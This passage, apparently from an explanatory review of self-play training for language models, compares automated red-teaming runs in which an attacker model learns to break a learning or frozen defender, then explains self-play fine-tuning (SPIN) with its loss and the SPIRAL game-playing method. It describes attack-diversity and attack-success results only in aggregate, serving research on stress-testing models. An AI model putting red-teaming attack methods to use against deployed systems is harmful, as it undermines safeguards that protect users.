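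Chance could account for some of the difference between the runs. The first two runs had identical settings until the first defender update, which came after the second attacker update, yet their diversity scores already differed by 0.16 at that point. With the earlier study's three runs included, the four runs with a learning defender averaged 0.76 at update 12. This average is closer to the frozen run's 0.496 than 0.891 is, but still well above it.

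The defender also changed very little. Each of its updates lasted only about 12 optimisation steps, and more than half of the training attacks were still succeeding late in the run. A defender that learned faster might have forced the attacker to vary its approach, as Liu and colleagues found with self-play, but their method differed from Tava's in so many ways that the reason for their better result is unclear. Both Tava and Bullwinkel suggest rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones, which would address the problem directly but could again lower the success rate.

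### Playing against the previous version

Self-play can also train language models to give better answers, with no attacker involved. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model's previous version as a frozen opponent. It needs a collection of prompts with good answers, usually written by people or a stronger model:

1. Freeze the current model and have it answer every prompt.
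2. Train a new copy to favour the good answer over the frozen model's answer.
3. Make the new copy the frozen opponent and repeat.

For a prompt *x*, let *y* be the good answer and *y*′ the frozen model's answer. If *p*ₜ is the frozen model and *p* the learner, training minimises the average of

$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left[-\lambda\left(\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

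The constant λ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the learner. At the start of a stage, the learner and the frozen model are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If λ = 1 and the learner doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the old one, the bracketed difference becomes log 4 and the loss falls to log 1.25, or about 0.22.

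Replacing the opponent matters because the learner can soon easily tell the good answers from its old ones, and a newer version makes mistakes that are harder to spot. In theory, the process stops when the model's answers have the same distribution as the good ones, because no learner can then tell them apart.

SPIN avoids rock-paper-scissors cycles because every stage trains the model toward the same collection of good answers, even though the opponent changes. This also limits what SPIN can achieve, since a model that matches the collection perfectly has nothing more to learn from it. If the collection covers only a narrow range of tasks, replacing the frozen opponent doesn't widen that range.

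SPIRAL, which shares two researchers with Self-RedTeam, uses self-play to improve a language model's reasoning. The model plays tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game against itself, then takes tests in mathematics and general reasoning. The researchers also trained models against fixed opponents and report that self-play improved reasoning more. They attribute the difference to the self-play opponent, which keeps improving, whereas a model can learn to exploit a fixed opponent's habits. A further comparison, with models trained for the same number of games against a varied pool of frozen opponents, would be needed to separate the effect of freezing from the effect of having only one opponent.
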